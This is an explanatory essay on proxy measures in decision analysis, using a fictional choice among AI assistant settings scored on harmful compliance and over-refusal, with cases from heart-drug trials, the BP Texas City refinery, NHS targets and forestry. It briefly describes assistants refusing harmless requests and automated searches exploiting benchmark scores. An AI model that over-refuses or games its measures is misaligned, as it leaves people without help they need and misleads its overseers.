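# Proxy attributes in decision analysis and the choice between AI safety and helpfulness metrics

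## The decision and its terms: objectives, measures and operating points

Decision analysis, the applied study of hard choices, helps people state what they want from a decision, measure how far each option would achieve it, and decide which trade-offs they would accept. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a founding text of the field, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa warned about proxy attributes, which are measures that relate only indirectly to what people care about. For example, the amount of exhaust gas that cars emit is a proxy for the illness the gas causes. Developers of AI assistants face the same problem when they decide how cautious an assistant should be, because they usually rely on benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of test requests, and most of those scores are proxies.

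### Three settings and two scores

Suppose a developer can release an assistant in one of three settings, which might differ in how strict a filter is or in how many examples of refusal went into the training data. The developer has run two tests on each setting. The first test uses harmful requests, such as a request for help making a weapon, and the harmful compliance rate is the share that the assistant answers with unsafe content. The second uses harmless requests, some of which look alarming (such as how to kill a process on a computer), and the over-refusal rate is the share that the assistant refuses. Lower is better for both rates. The figures are fictional.

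| Setting | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4% | 1% |
| B | 2% | 3% |
| C | 1% | 8% |

None of the three operating points beats another on both scores. Going from A to B halves harmful compliance but triples over-refusal. Going from B to C halves harmful compliance again but raises over-refusal from 3% to 8%.

In decision analysis, one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If h is the harmful compliance rate and r is the over-refusal rate, setting X dominates setting Y when h(X) ≤ h(Y) and r(X) ≤ r(Y), with at least one inequality strict. The frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. A, B and C are all on it because none of them dominates another. A fourth setting with 3% harmful compliance and 4% over-refusal would not be on it, because B has lower rates of both. A setting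 with 2% and 5% would not be either, because it ties with B on harmful compliance and has a higher over-refusal rate.

The developer can discard dominated settings without deciding whether safety or helpfulness matters more, provided that the two scores cover everything the developer cares about. If the developer also cared about accuracy, and a discarded setting gave more accurate answers, adding a column for accuracy would put that setting back on the frontier. Keeney (1975) observed in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that once the dominated options are out, any further gain on one objective comes at the expense of another. The operating point is the option on the frontier that the developer chooses to use, and the table does not determine that choice.

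The structure is much older than AI. For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney worked with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. If she ordered too little, the hospital could run short when doctors asked for blood, while if she ordered too much, some would pass its legal lifetime, then twenty-one days in most American hospitals, before it was used. Her two measures were the percentage of blood in shortage and the percentage that went out of date, and a policy that lowered one tended to raise the other. Keeney questioned her about her preferences and used the answers to build a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers more. He thought it represented her preferences reasonably well.

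Even if the developer never writes such a formula down, choosing a setting implies something about it. Let w be the number of percentage points of over-refusal that the developer would accept to reduce harmful compliance by one point, and assume for simplicity that w is the same everywhere in the table. Each setting's total score, in points of over-refusal, is w × h + r, and lower is better. The score is 4w + 1 for A, 2w + 3 for B and w + 8 for C. A has the lowest score when w is below 1, B when w is between 1 and 5, and C when w is above 5. A developer who chooses B because it looks like a sensible middle has implicitly put w somewhere in the wide range between 1 and 5.

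A value trade-off is how much of one objective the decision maker would give up for a stated gain on another. The number w resembles a value trade-off but isn't quite one, because it trades one score for another, and it isn't clear that anyone values the scores themselves.

### Objectives, and the question "why does this matter?"

An objective is something the decision maker wants more or less of, such as harm to people. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Keeney recommends writing each objective as a verb and an object ("avoid pollution of the aquifer") and then sorting the list into fundamental and means objectives. A fundamental objective matters for its own sake in the decision at hand; life and health are his examples. A means objective matters only because it helps achieve another objective.

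People often mistake means for ends because means are usually easier to see and act on. Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking* illustrates this with the US Environmental Protection Agency and carbon monoxide. The agency could aim to reduce emissions, the gas's concentration in the air, the population's exposure to it, or its effects on health.

An analyst can move along this chain by asking why each item matters. The agency wants lower emissions because less carbon monoxide then builds up in the air. The concentration matters because people breathe the air, and a high concentration where nobody is present does not harm human health. Exposure matters because carbon monoxide makes people ill and can kill them. Asking why health matters does not lead to any further thing that the agency is trying to bring about. Health matters in itself, so it is the fundamental objective for this decision,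 and reducing emissions, concentration and exposure are means to it.

Each step along the chain also gives the agency more options. If the goal is lower emissions, it can regulate engines. If the goal is less exposure, it can also try to keep traffic away from where people spend their time. If the goal is better health, it can also promote carbon monoxide alarms or quicker treatment. A decision maker who stops too early will measure the wrong thing and may also overlook good options.

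An objective can also be too broad. Health contributes to the quality of people's lives, but most of what determines that quality is outside the agency's control. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program*, a guide for managers of natural resources, sensibly recommends stopping at the broadest objective that the available options directly influence and the decision maker can control. For a manager who wants to keep an endangered bird from extinction, the guide lists higher reproductive success as a means. The question is also used well outside environmental policy. *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, a study of Swiss maternity care, used almost the same wording to separate intermediate goals from those that mattered in themselves.

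Objectives rarely form a single chain from means to end, because one means objective can serve several fundamental objectives, and to quite different degrees. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney remarks that people who develop air pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million of various pollutants. If they had asked the people affected what they valued, they would have heard about health, visibility and jobs. Keeney's pipeline example is more complicated. Following authorized safety procedures helps to ensure good construction, which reduces accidents. Fewer accidents mean fewer deaths and less environmental damage, and they also keep the pipeline running, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue.

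Keeney advises against scoring options on means objectives alongside the fundamental objectives they serve, because the same benefit then counts twice. If the developer gave credit for fewer people harmed and further credit for a stricter filter, the harm the filter prevents would be counted twice. The developer's table may also leave out objectives that matter. Keeney reports research finding that people typically write down only about half of the values relevant to a decision that is important to them, and that the ones they miss matter as much to them as the ones they list. Such omissions are easy to overlook in a table with two columns. Someone choosing among A, B and C might also care whether the assistant protects private information, or whether it explains its refusals in a way that helps the user look for help elsewhere, and the developer has measured neither.

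### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

Once the objectives are clear, the decision maker needs a scale for measuring how well each option would meet each objective. Such a scale is called an attribute. Keeney's example is profit in 1975, measured in thousands of dollars, where a level of 188 means $188,000. The objective is to make money, and the attribute specifies the kind of money (profit), the period and the unit.

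Attributes come in three kinds, and choosing a restaurant for dinner with a friend involves all of them. A natural attribute is a commonly understood scale that measures the objective directly. For the objective of not spending much, the bill in dollars is a natural attribute. A constructed attribute is a scale built for the decision because no natural one exists. If the friends want a place where they can talk, they might grade restaurants on three levels: an ordinary voice carries across the table, they have to lean in, or they have to shout. Each level has a description, so two people who have been to the same restaurant would probably grade it alike. A proxy attribute measures something related to the objective instead of the objective itself. If the friends want good food but haven't eaten at any of the restaurants, they might look at the length of the queue outside. A long queue is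 some evidence of good cooking, but also of low prices, a small dining room or a recent mention in a newspaper.

Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, illustrate the same three kinds of attribute with the choice of a site for a factory in Brazil. Logistic costs had a natural attribute, US dollars. For the availability of skilled labour, the analysts wrote a set of labels, ranging from a wide supply of workers from similar plants in the region to a plant that would have to train all its new employees. The client was also concerned about getting planning permission, which the analysts measured by the number of months the application would take to process. This is a proxy, because the processing time does not determine whether permission is granted.

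The months are as familiar a unit as dollars, yet they measure the wrong thing. Franco and Montibeller allow for this by classifying attributes on two separate dimensions, direct or proxy and natural or constructed. Their definitions blur the scheme somewhat, because they describe both natural and constructed attributes as measuring the concern directly, which leaves no clear place for a proxy on the second dimension. The distinction is still sound, because a familiar unit does not make a measure direct. A percentage on a benchmark looks as natural as the percentage of blood that goes out of date, but the developer can't judge from the unit how far the benchmark is from the objective.

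The vocabulary developed over about three decades. The manuscript of Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book circulated in a small number of copies as Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. Keeney's 1992 book placed natural, constructed and proxy attributes within a general method that starts from values before turning to options. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) added a procedure for choosing among the three kinds and listed five properties that any good attribute should have.

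Keeney and Raiffa worried about the demands that proxies make on human judgment. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) tested this worry experimentally. It defines a proxy attribute as an indirect measure of an ultimate decision objective, and summarizes the argument that to say how much a change in a proxy is worth, a person has to make complex inferences, perhaps too complex for anyone to make consistently, and the answers may be biased. In the carbon monoxide chain, if an official must say how much money it is worth spending to cut emissions by a tenth, a considered answer requires estimating how much the concentration would fall, how many people breathe that air and for how long, and how many fewer of them would become ill. The official must then decide what avoiding those illnesses is worth, and only this last question is about values. An official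 who simply names a figure answers all these questions implicitly and cannot explain how.

The developer is in the same position as the official. A low harmful compliance rate matters because an assistant that gives unsafe content on a test may also give it to real users, some of whom might act on it in ways that hurt people. Over-refusal matters because an assistant that refuses harmless test requests may also refuse real ones, leaving people without help they needed. The scores measure only the first step in these chains of consequences, while the fundamental objectives concern the last. To set w sensibly, the developer would first have to convert A, B and C into consequences for people.

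Keeney insists that quantitative analysis supplies insight and that only people make decisions. But because the axes are proxies, a person who chooses B is choosing 2% on one set of test requests and 3% on another, along with whatever those figures turn out to mean once the assistant is in use. This is a pressing problem because AI systems, including experimental "automated alignment researchers", now search for training methods by benchmark score. People still set the measures and decide how to balance them, so a gap between a score and its objective now affects the search as well as the final choice.

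## How to choose a measure for each objective

Keeney and Robin Gregory say in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* that an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. These properties can conflict. For example, it may be impossible to get data for the most direct measure of an objective.

### The five properties

An attribute is unambiguous if there is a clear relationship between what happens and the level that people record. The amount of waste heat put into a river meets this condition. Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, gives it as the attribute for the objective of reducing that heat. Ratings of the threat to a habitat as "high", "medium" or "low" are ambiguous unless someone has defined each word, because two people can look at the same habitat and choose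 different words.

Bands can be ambiguous in a milder way. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a case study of an invasive species, sorts the cost of each control method into four bands, one of which runs from 50,000 to 250,000 Swedish kronor. The cost determines the band, but someone who sees only the band can't tell whether the method costs 60,000 kronor or 240,000. Bands this wide may be good enough if the costs are rough guesses.

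A comprehensive attribute covers the full range of possible outcomes. The probability that a species goes extinct does this, since every possible value lies between 0 and 1. Thompson's *Week 3*, slides for a course on managing natural resources, shows a constructed scale for the damage that development does to wetlands. The scale covers estuaries and riparian areas, the strips of land along rivers and streams.

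| Level | Riparian area | Estuary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No loss | 300 acres or more restored |
| 1 | No loss | Under 300 acres restored |
| 2 | No loss | No loss |
| 3 | Under 300 acres lost | Under 300 acres lost |
| 4 | Under 300 acres lost | 300 acres or more lost |
| 5 | 300 acres or more lost | 300 acres or more lost |

Most projects are easy to place on this scale. But it has no level for a project that destroys 400 acres of riparian area and 100 acres of estuary, or for one that destroys riparian land and restores estuary to compensate, which a builder might well propose. Whoever grades these projects will have to improvise a rating.

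A direct attribute describes the consequence that people care about. Thompson offers the number of yawns as a measure of how bored students are, which is a proxy. A tired student may yawn through a lecture that interests her, and a bored student may look out of the window instead of yawning. Asking the students after class how bored they were would be more direct.

An attribute is operational only if people can get the information it requires. Wildlife managers can use the number of animals harvested per permit as a proxy for hunter satisfaction. An agency that issues the permits and collects harvest reports already has both numbers, so this proxy is operational even though it isn't direct. Baecher had more trouble finding a measure of damage to ecosystems. He considered an index of diversity, but saw that a nuclear plant's effect on it might be hard to estimate, because an analyst would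 need a forecast for every species in the chosen set. He fell back on the population of a single species.

The diversity index also shows how an attribute can fail to be understandable. Its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of all individuals that belong to species i. Suppose a pond holds 500 fish of each of two species. Each share is 0.5, so H is about 0.69 using natural logarithms. If the plant kills nine-tenths of each species, the shares stay the same and so does H. If it kills fish of only one species until the split is 90 to 10, H drops to about 0.33, although far more fish survive than in the first case. The number of fish is a cruder measure of an ecosystem, but everyone understands it. A decision maker would have very little basis for saying how much money a change of 0.1 in H is worth, and Baecher warned that such measures may be meaningless to the person deciding.

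Whether a measure is understandable depends on who has to use it. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, acknowledges that lay people may find its objectives hard to understand. The analysts built the list of objectives with and for experts, and they assumed that any biodiversity specialist would know what a good fish status was and would agree with the suggested way of measuring it. That is reasonable while specialists make the decision, but if a town council had to decide whether to pay for the work, someone would have to explain the objectives and measures in lay terms.

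People who measure health care quality use a similar list. *Reporting standards for guideline-based performance measures* describes a comparison of four national approaches (Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia). All four use relevance, clarity of definition, feasibility, reliability and validity as criteria for a measure. Clarity of definition is close to Keeney and Gregory's "unambiguous", feasibility to their "operational", and validity to their "direct". Their list has no separate criterion for reliability, which means that repeated measurements give the same result, but an ambiguous scale will usually be unreliable as well.

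### Deaths or years of life

An attribute can meet all five criteria and still contain a value judgment that the decision maker would reject. For an agency that wants to minimize the loss of life, the number of deaths is a natural measure. In his 1992 book, Keeney points out that this measure makes a ten-year-old's death and an eighty-year-old's death equally bad. The agency could instead count expected years of life lost. The child loses 66 years and the older person 6, so the child's death counts as eleven times as bad.

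The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose one program would prevent the deaths of two ten-year-olds, and another that costs the same would prevent the deaths of ten eighty-year-olds. The program for older people prevents five times as many deaths, but the program for children saves more than twice as many years of life, 132 against 60. An analyst who picks the unit therefore in effect picks the program, perhaps without noticing or without the authority to do so.

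In 1975, Baecher credited Keeney with the observation that deaths and life expectancy both seem to be natural measures but give scales that are not equivalent. Baecher added that a simple count of deaths hides how they happen. A nuclear plant might cause one "statistical" death by continuously releasing a little radiation, or one death in an accident. Baecher recommended asking the decision maker whether these are equally bad, since a particular decision maker might not think so.

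Counting years of life lost involves a value judgment, just as counting deaths does. It makes a year of life at eleven worth the same as a year at eighty-one, and it ignores how healthy the person would have been. Neither count fits the view of someone who thinks the child's death is three times as bad as the older person's, rather than eleven times. The agency could then report deaths separately for each age group and have the decision maker state the trade-off openly. That requires more columns and an uncomfortable conversation, but the person accountable for the decision would make the judgment.

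### Natural, constructed or proxy

An analyst who follows Keeney and Gregory's decision model looks for a good natural attribute first, constructs a scale if there isn't one, and accepts a proxy when neither is practical. Natural attributes come first because people already know what the levels mean. They also tend to produce agreement, because two people who measure the same thing on a natural scale should get the same number (Game, 2013, *Steps to Better Metrology*).

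A natural scale can sometimes be used even when data are lacking. Game, writing for colleagues at the Nature Conservancy, advises asking experts for estimates in the natural unit. If nobody has counted the birds in a marsh, an ornithologist can still estimate that there are about 400, and a later count can show how far off the estimate was. A score of 3 out of 5 for the health of the population would be much harder to check.

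If no single natural attribute fits, the objective may be several objectives. In the discussions behind Baecher's paper, participants decided that an accident while transporting nuclear material would have effects beyond its cost, and called these effects "inconvenience". Nobody can measure inconvenience in that sense. Baecher broke the impact of an accident into four parts: cost, radiation risk, political impact, and disruption of public services and the economy. The analysts could then add the cost to the plant's other costs and the radiation risk to its other radiation risks. Only the political impact and the disruption still needed a subjective scale.

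Thompson gives a similar example about protecting hemlock trees. The managers split the objective into parts, including the size, structure, and health of a stand. They could then measure size in acres and part of the structure by the percentage of hemlock in the overstory, the upper layer of the forest. Health still needed a constructed scale, with four levels that combine the percentages of dead and defoliated trees.

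Splitting adds work for the decision maker, who has to weigh every additional attribute against all the others. Baecher proposed keeping disruption separate only if it turned out to matter in its own right. Otherwise, the analysts could treat it as an economic cost and have one fewer attribute.

Baecher would try a proxy before a subjective scale, which is the opposite of the order above. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because his subjective index is a weaker alternative to a proxy than a constructed scale with described levels. To measure how far each plan would keep future options open, his index assigns 0 to the least flexible plan, 1 to the most flexible, and numbers in between to the rest. The numbers have no descriptions, so a second person could neither apply the index nor check it. Many analysts would sensibly choose a pollutant concentration over an index like that.

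### Building a constructed scale

The developer in the earlier example might want the assistant to explain its refusals in a way that helps people find help elsewhere. No natural unit exists for this. If the developer asked raters for a mark from 1 to 5, each of them would have to decide privately what a 3 was. It would be better to collect a few dozen refusals, sort them from worst to best, and write down what separates the groups. The result might look like this:

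| Level | Description |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The assistant refuses and suggests that the user has bad intentions. |
| 1 | The assistant refuses politely but gives no reason. |
| 2 | The assistant gives a reason but does not say where else to look. |
| 3 | The assistant gives a reason and names a suitable source of help. |

The developer should then test the scale on refusals that weren't used to write it. The developer will soon find one that gives no reason but names a good helpline, and the scale will have no level for it. Placing it requires deciding whether a reason matters more to users than a referral, which is a value judgment, like the choice between counting deaths and counting years of life lost.

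Published scales have similar problems. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* grades how feasible each control method is. Methods at the top level face no major obstacles, and those at the next level face obstacles that people can overcome under current law and policy. Methods below that are controversial and need a lot of preparation, and those at the bottom are highly controversial and may conflict with the law. These descriptions are far more useful than bare numbers, but they combine controversy and preparation in one scale, so a method that nobody objects to but that would take years to prepare is hard to place.

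The number of levels should depend on the decision. In *Scale construction from a decisional viewpoint*, Smithson asks how many cutoffs are useful to a rational agent and where they should go, given the agent's preferences and attitude to risk. If the developer only needs to know whether the refusals are good enough for release, a single cutoff may be enough, and more levels would add work without changing the decision. But too few levels can hide differences that matter. Level 3 of the wetland scale, for example, covers both a project that destroys one acre of each habitat and one that destroys 299 acres of each.

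The next test is whether raters agree. Suppose two raters grade the same 100 refusals and give the same level to 80 of them. If each rater puts 70 refusals at level 2 and 10 at each of the other three levels, they would agree on about 52 by chance (0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. The developer would want to look at the 20 disagreements, rewrite the descriptions that caused them, and have the raters grade a new batch. Each round takes time from raters who probably have other work.

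Some evidence suggests that analysts in other fields find this hard. The review *Multi-criteria decision analysis for health technology assessment* found twenty studies that mentioned problems with defining criteria and constructing attributes, or a lack of guidance on how to do it. The review suggests that researchers have not always given this stage full attention. It warns that badly designed attributes may cause later steps to fail and may draw criticism that people interpret them subjectively.

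Even when raters agree perfectly, arithmetic on the levels can mislead. Game illustrates this with planning tools that his own organization used. The tools gave a habitat 4 points for a rating of Very Good, 3.5 for Good, 2.5 for Fair and 1 for Poor, and then averaged its ratings for size, condition and landscape context. A habitat with three Fairs totals 7.5 points, and one with two Goods and a Poor totals 8, so the second ranks higher. It would rank lower if Good were worth less than 3.25 points, and no fact about either habitat determines whether Good should be worth more or less than that.

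Game suggests asking whether everyone would agree that a 4 is twice as good as a 2. Comparing averages requires only the weaker condition that equal steps in the numbers stand for equal steps in value. To establish this, the decision maker can say, for example, whether going from Poor to Fair is worth more than going from Fair to Good, and by how much. Game also recommends a finer scale, such as 0 to 100, where it helps to preserve these distances, though more numbers do not by themselves make the steps equal.

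Adding up separate ratings also requires judging that a point is worth the same whichever rating it comes from. The Apgar score for newborn babies, which Thompson uses as an example of a constructed attribute, gives 0 to 2 points for each of five signs: muscle tone, pulse, reflexes, skin colour and breathing. A total above 7 indicates a healthy baby. A baby who loses one point on each of two signs gets the same total, 8, as a baby who loses both points on one sign.

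### When a proxy is the better choice

A proxy can save most of this effort. Often someone has already collected the data, one more measurement costs little, and two people who follow the same procedure get nearly the same number. Baecher says that pollution studies often use the concentration of a pollutant in place of the illness rate because concentration is easy to measure. An instrument can measure the concentration today, whereas some illnesses take years to appear and have other causes.

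To measure hunter satisfaction directly, a manager could ask hunters to rate their season from "very unsatisfied" to "very satisfied". But two hunters who had much the same season may tick different boxes, and the ones who return the form may not be typical. More seriously, the manager needs to predict satisfaction under rules that are not yet in force, and can't survey hunters about a season that hasn't happened. The number of animals harvested per permit is easier to forecast and to check afterwards. If the manager is choosing between two opening dates, and the date affects hunters mainly by changing their chance of success, the harvest rate may well be the better measure.

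The harvest rate would be a bad measure of hunter satisfaction if one option let twice as many hunters into the same forest, because the rate might hold steady while the crowding made hunters enjoy the day less. Ranking the options by the proxy x gives the same order as ranking them by the objective y if y = f(x), where f always increases and is the same for every option. The two opening dates roughly satisfy this condition, but the crowded forest does not, because the same harvest rate now goes with less satisfaction. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the order, so the manager also needs to know how steep f is to say how much money a higher harvest rate is worth.

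For radiation, Baecher recommended keeping the proxy, radiation dose, out of the value judgments where possible. The analyst would ask the decision maker about illness and death, then use estimated probabilities to connect these to the dose. One reason Baecher gave was that preferences about doses don't last. National standards had changed as scientists learned more about radiation's effects, and he doubted that people's feelings about illness and death had changed nearly as much.

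*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* develops a related idea for a decision maker who receives a list of attributes without a chance to consider what she wants. She first identifies her objectives, then builds models that predict from the attributes how well each objective will be met, and states her preferences over the objectives. If x stands for an option's scores on the attributes and y for a possible consequence, one way to write the option's value is Σ P(y | x) u(y), summed over the consequences. P(y | x) is the probability of y given the scores and represents her beliefs about the world, while u(y) is the utility of y and represents her values.

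To fill in P, the developer choosing among settings A, B and C would have to estimate how many people are harmed for each point of harmful compliance, and how many go without help they needed for each point of over-refusal. The estimates might be poor, but colleagues could see, debate and correct them when evidence came in.

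## Known cases in which a proxy misled the decision

Estimates that link a proxy to an objective can be badly wrong, and people have sometimes acted on them for years before anyone checked. Proxies fail in four main ways. A proxy can improve while the objective gets worse, or it can cover only part of the objective. People can change their behavior to meet the measure without achieving the objective. And a measure can contain an unstated value judgment. The examples of these failures, one for each, come from medicine, oil refining, public health care and forestry.

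### Heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats

In the 1980s, doctors had to decide whether to give drugs to heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats that caused few or no symptoms. Survivors with these beats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors often treated the beats with antiarrhythmic drugs (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). The objective was to prevent deaths, and the proxy was the number of extra beats, which a doctor could count from a portable heart recording.

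Extra heartbeats are associated with sudden death, so drugs that suppress them seemed likely to prevent it. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on all 2,309 patients they recruited, and one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). They randomly assigned only these patients to receive either the drug or a placebo, so they were testing the drugs on people in whom the proxy had already improved.

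Patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, did much worse than patients on placebo over an average of ten months.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The last row shows that the drugs increased the events doctors had prescribed them to prevent. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (summarized in Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators still could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

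An individual doctor would have had little chance of noticing the extra deaths. Of 50 such patients, one or two would die within ten months without the drugs, and about four with them. Some people die after a heart attack whatever their doctor does, and the recordings of those four patients might well have improved before they died. The investigators found the error only because they counted deaths and had a placebo group for comparison. They did not know whether the result applied to other patients who might be given such drugs.

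### Injury rates at the Texas City refinery

BP's executives had to decide how much to spend on an aging oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, and whether its safety problems were serious enough for them to step in. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting one of its units overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid while an instrument wrongly showed the level falling. The liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the vapor exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The dead were contractors working in and around trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the equipment that released the liquid.

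The objective at BP's Texas City refinery was to keep people from being hurt or killed. BP relied mainly on the recordable injury rate, which is the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. The rate excludes deaths, so the three deaths at the refinery in 2004 did not raise it. In July of that year, the refinery's managers told the visiting chief executive of BP's refining business that the injury rate was the best ever.

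The main problem was that BP confused two kinds of safety, not that deaths were left out. After the explosion, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review safety at its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal accidents, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process accidents, such as leaks, fires and explosions. A personal accident usually hurts one worker, while a process accident can kill many. The two kinds also need different precautions, since better footwear prevents falls but not pipe corrosion. The panel found that BP had made real progress on personal safety and had mistaken this for evidence that process safety was acceptable.

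Major accidents are too rare for BP to have measured their risk by counting them. Suppose a refinery has a 5% chance of a major accident each year. Its chance of going five years without one is about 77%. If the annual risk were 10%, that chance would still be about 59%, so five years without a major accident is weak evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 10%. BP therefore needed a proxy, and it had better ones than the one it used. Annual leaks at Texas City rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks that the refinery completed on time fell from 95% to 79%.

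These figures had little influence because they did not affect anyone's pay. In the refinery's bonus plan, cost categories counted for 50% and safety for 10%. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the plan was the injury rate. The refinery's process safety manager said that the completion of safety tasks had declined since BP dropped that measure from the bonus formula in 2003. Consultants who surveyed the workforce shortly before the explosion were told that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about a catastrophe.

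The clearest evidence that the proxy changed a decision comes from BP's vice president for health and safety in refining. He said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. The refinery's own safety plan of March 15, 2005 included a warning that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance might be the best ever.

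The injury rate was one of several causes. BP had also sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, and the operators had probably been exhausted after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the federal workplace safety agency had also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high, which drew attention away from places like Texas City. British regulators had already investigated accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland and concluded, in a report BP had before the explosion, that personal injury measures are an unreliable guide to the risk of a major accident.

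### Response times and waiting times in England

At Texas City, managers neglected what the measure left out. People can also try to improve the measured result directly, especially if their jobs depend on it. From 2001, the British government gave each National Health Service organization in England a star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, of which a few key targets mattered most. The ratings helped decide which managers gained more independence and which risked losing their jobs. The objective was prompt and effective care, but many of the key targets concerned time. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the effects of the ratings.

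Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, before the star ratings, some services managed only about 40%. By the end of the first year in which the target counted toward the ratings, the worst service managed nearly 70%. But an inquiry found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. On a graph, accurately recorded response times fall unevenly as the minutes pass, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few responses just after it.

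The definitions also allowed other adjustments. Services disagreed about when to start the clock, and the share of emergency calls they classed as immediately life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside to towns. Doing so could let ambulances reach more calls within eight minutes, but rural patients would wait longer, and unlike a falsified record, the change would not show up in an audit of the times.

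Emergency departments had four hours to deal with each patient. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them in time, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving the department within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported that they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 19 percentage points.

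The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe happened at a hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. The hospital did not need to falsify its data, because new patients were seeing a doctor sooner, but the measure did not include the harm to follow-up patients.

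Evidence of these practices emerged piecemeal, from inquiries, patient surveys and spot checks. No one systematically audited the figures, although many came from the organizations whose ratings depended on them. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, found that nine hospital trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases became known only after pressure from outsiders.

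The targets also had real benefits. By March 2003, almost no one in England was waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which did not use star ratings, the shares of patients waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a profile of Bevan's research by LSE, Bevan's university, writes that the approach undoubtedly worked because it made managers concentrate on waiting times. But Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine.

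Much of the fall in long waits for planned treatment was probably real. Spot checks at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 but deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three, which seems too little to explain a difference of 10 to 22 percentage points. The ambulance figures are less reliable because the adjustments were much more common. Neither set of figures shows what patients not covered by a target lost as a result. The people responding to the targets in England understood what the targets were for, whereas an automated search can exploit a measure without anyone intending it.

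### Biodiversity indicators for forests

A forest manager who wants to protect biodiversity when deciding where to allow logging can't measure every living thing in the forest, so the manager uses indicators such as the number of bird species or the amount of dead wood. In *Ten common mistakes in designing biodiversity indicators for forest policy*, Failing and Gregory (2003) trace the mistakes to two failures. People do not make clear the values behind their choice of indicators, and they do not combine science and values in measures that are meaningful to the decision maker. One consequence is that policy-level trade-offs stay hidden.

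A made-up example shows how this can happen. An agency scores two logging plans from 0 to 100 on three indicators and averages them.

| Indicator | Plan X | Plan Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deer | 80 | 50 |
| Grouse | 80 | 50 |
| Old-forest beetles | 20 | 65 |
| Average | 60 | 55 |

Plan X wins. Now suppose a colleague points out that deer and grouse are both game animals and merges them into one indicator. Plan X has 80 for game and 20 for beetles, an average of 50. Plan Y has 50 and 65, an average of 57.5, so it now wins. The forest and the biologists' forecasts for every species are the same. Only the weight on game animals has changed, from two-thirds to half. Whoever drew up the list of indicators chose that weight, perhaps while thinking only about which surveys were already available.

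Adding more indicators does not solve this problem. *Sustainable Management Indicators* (2012), which compares the principles in two Canadian articles with experience in forest management, notes that a system of multiple indicators sometimes conceals implicit choices. A long list looks thorough, and readers may take it for a neutral description of the forest. Decision makers in this example do not see that there is a trade-off, whereas in other cases they may see it and still misjudge the weight that a proxy deserves.

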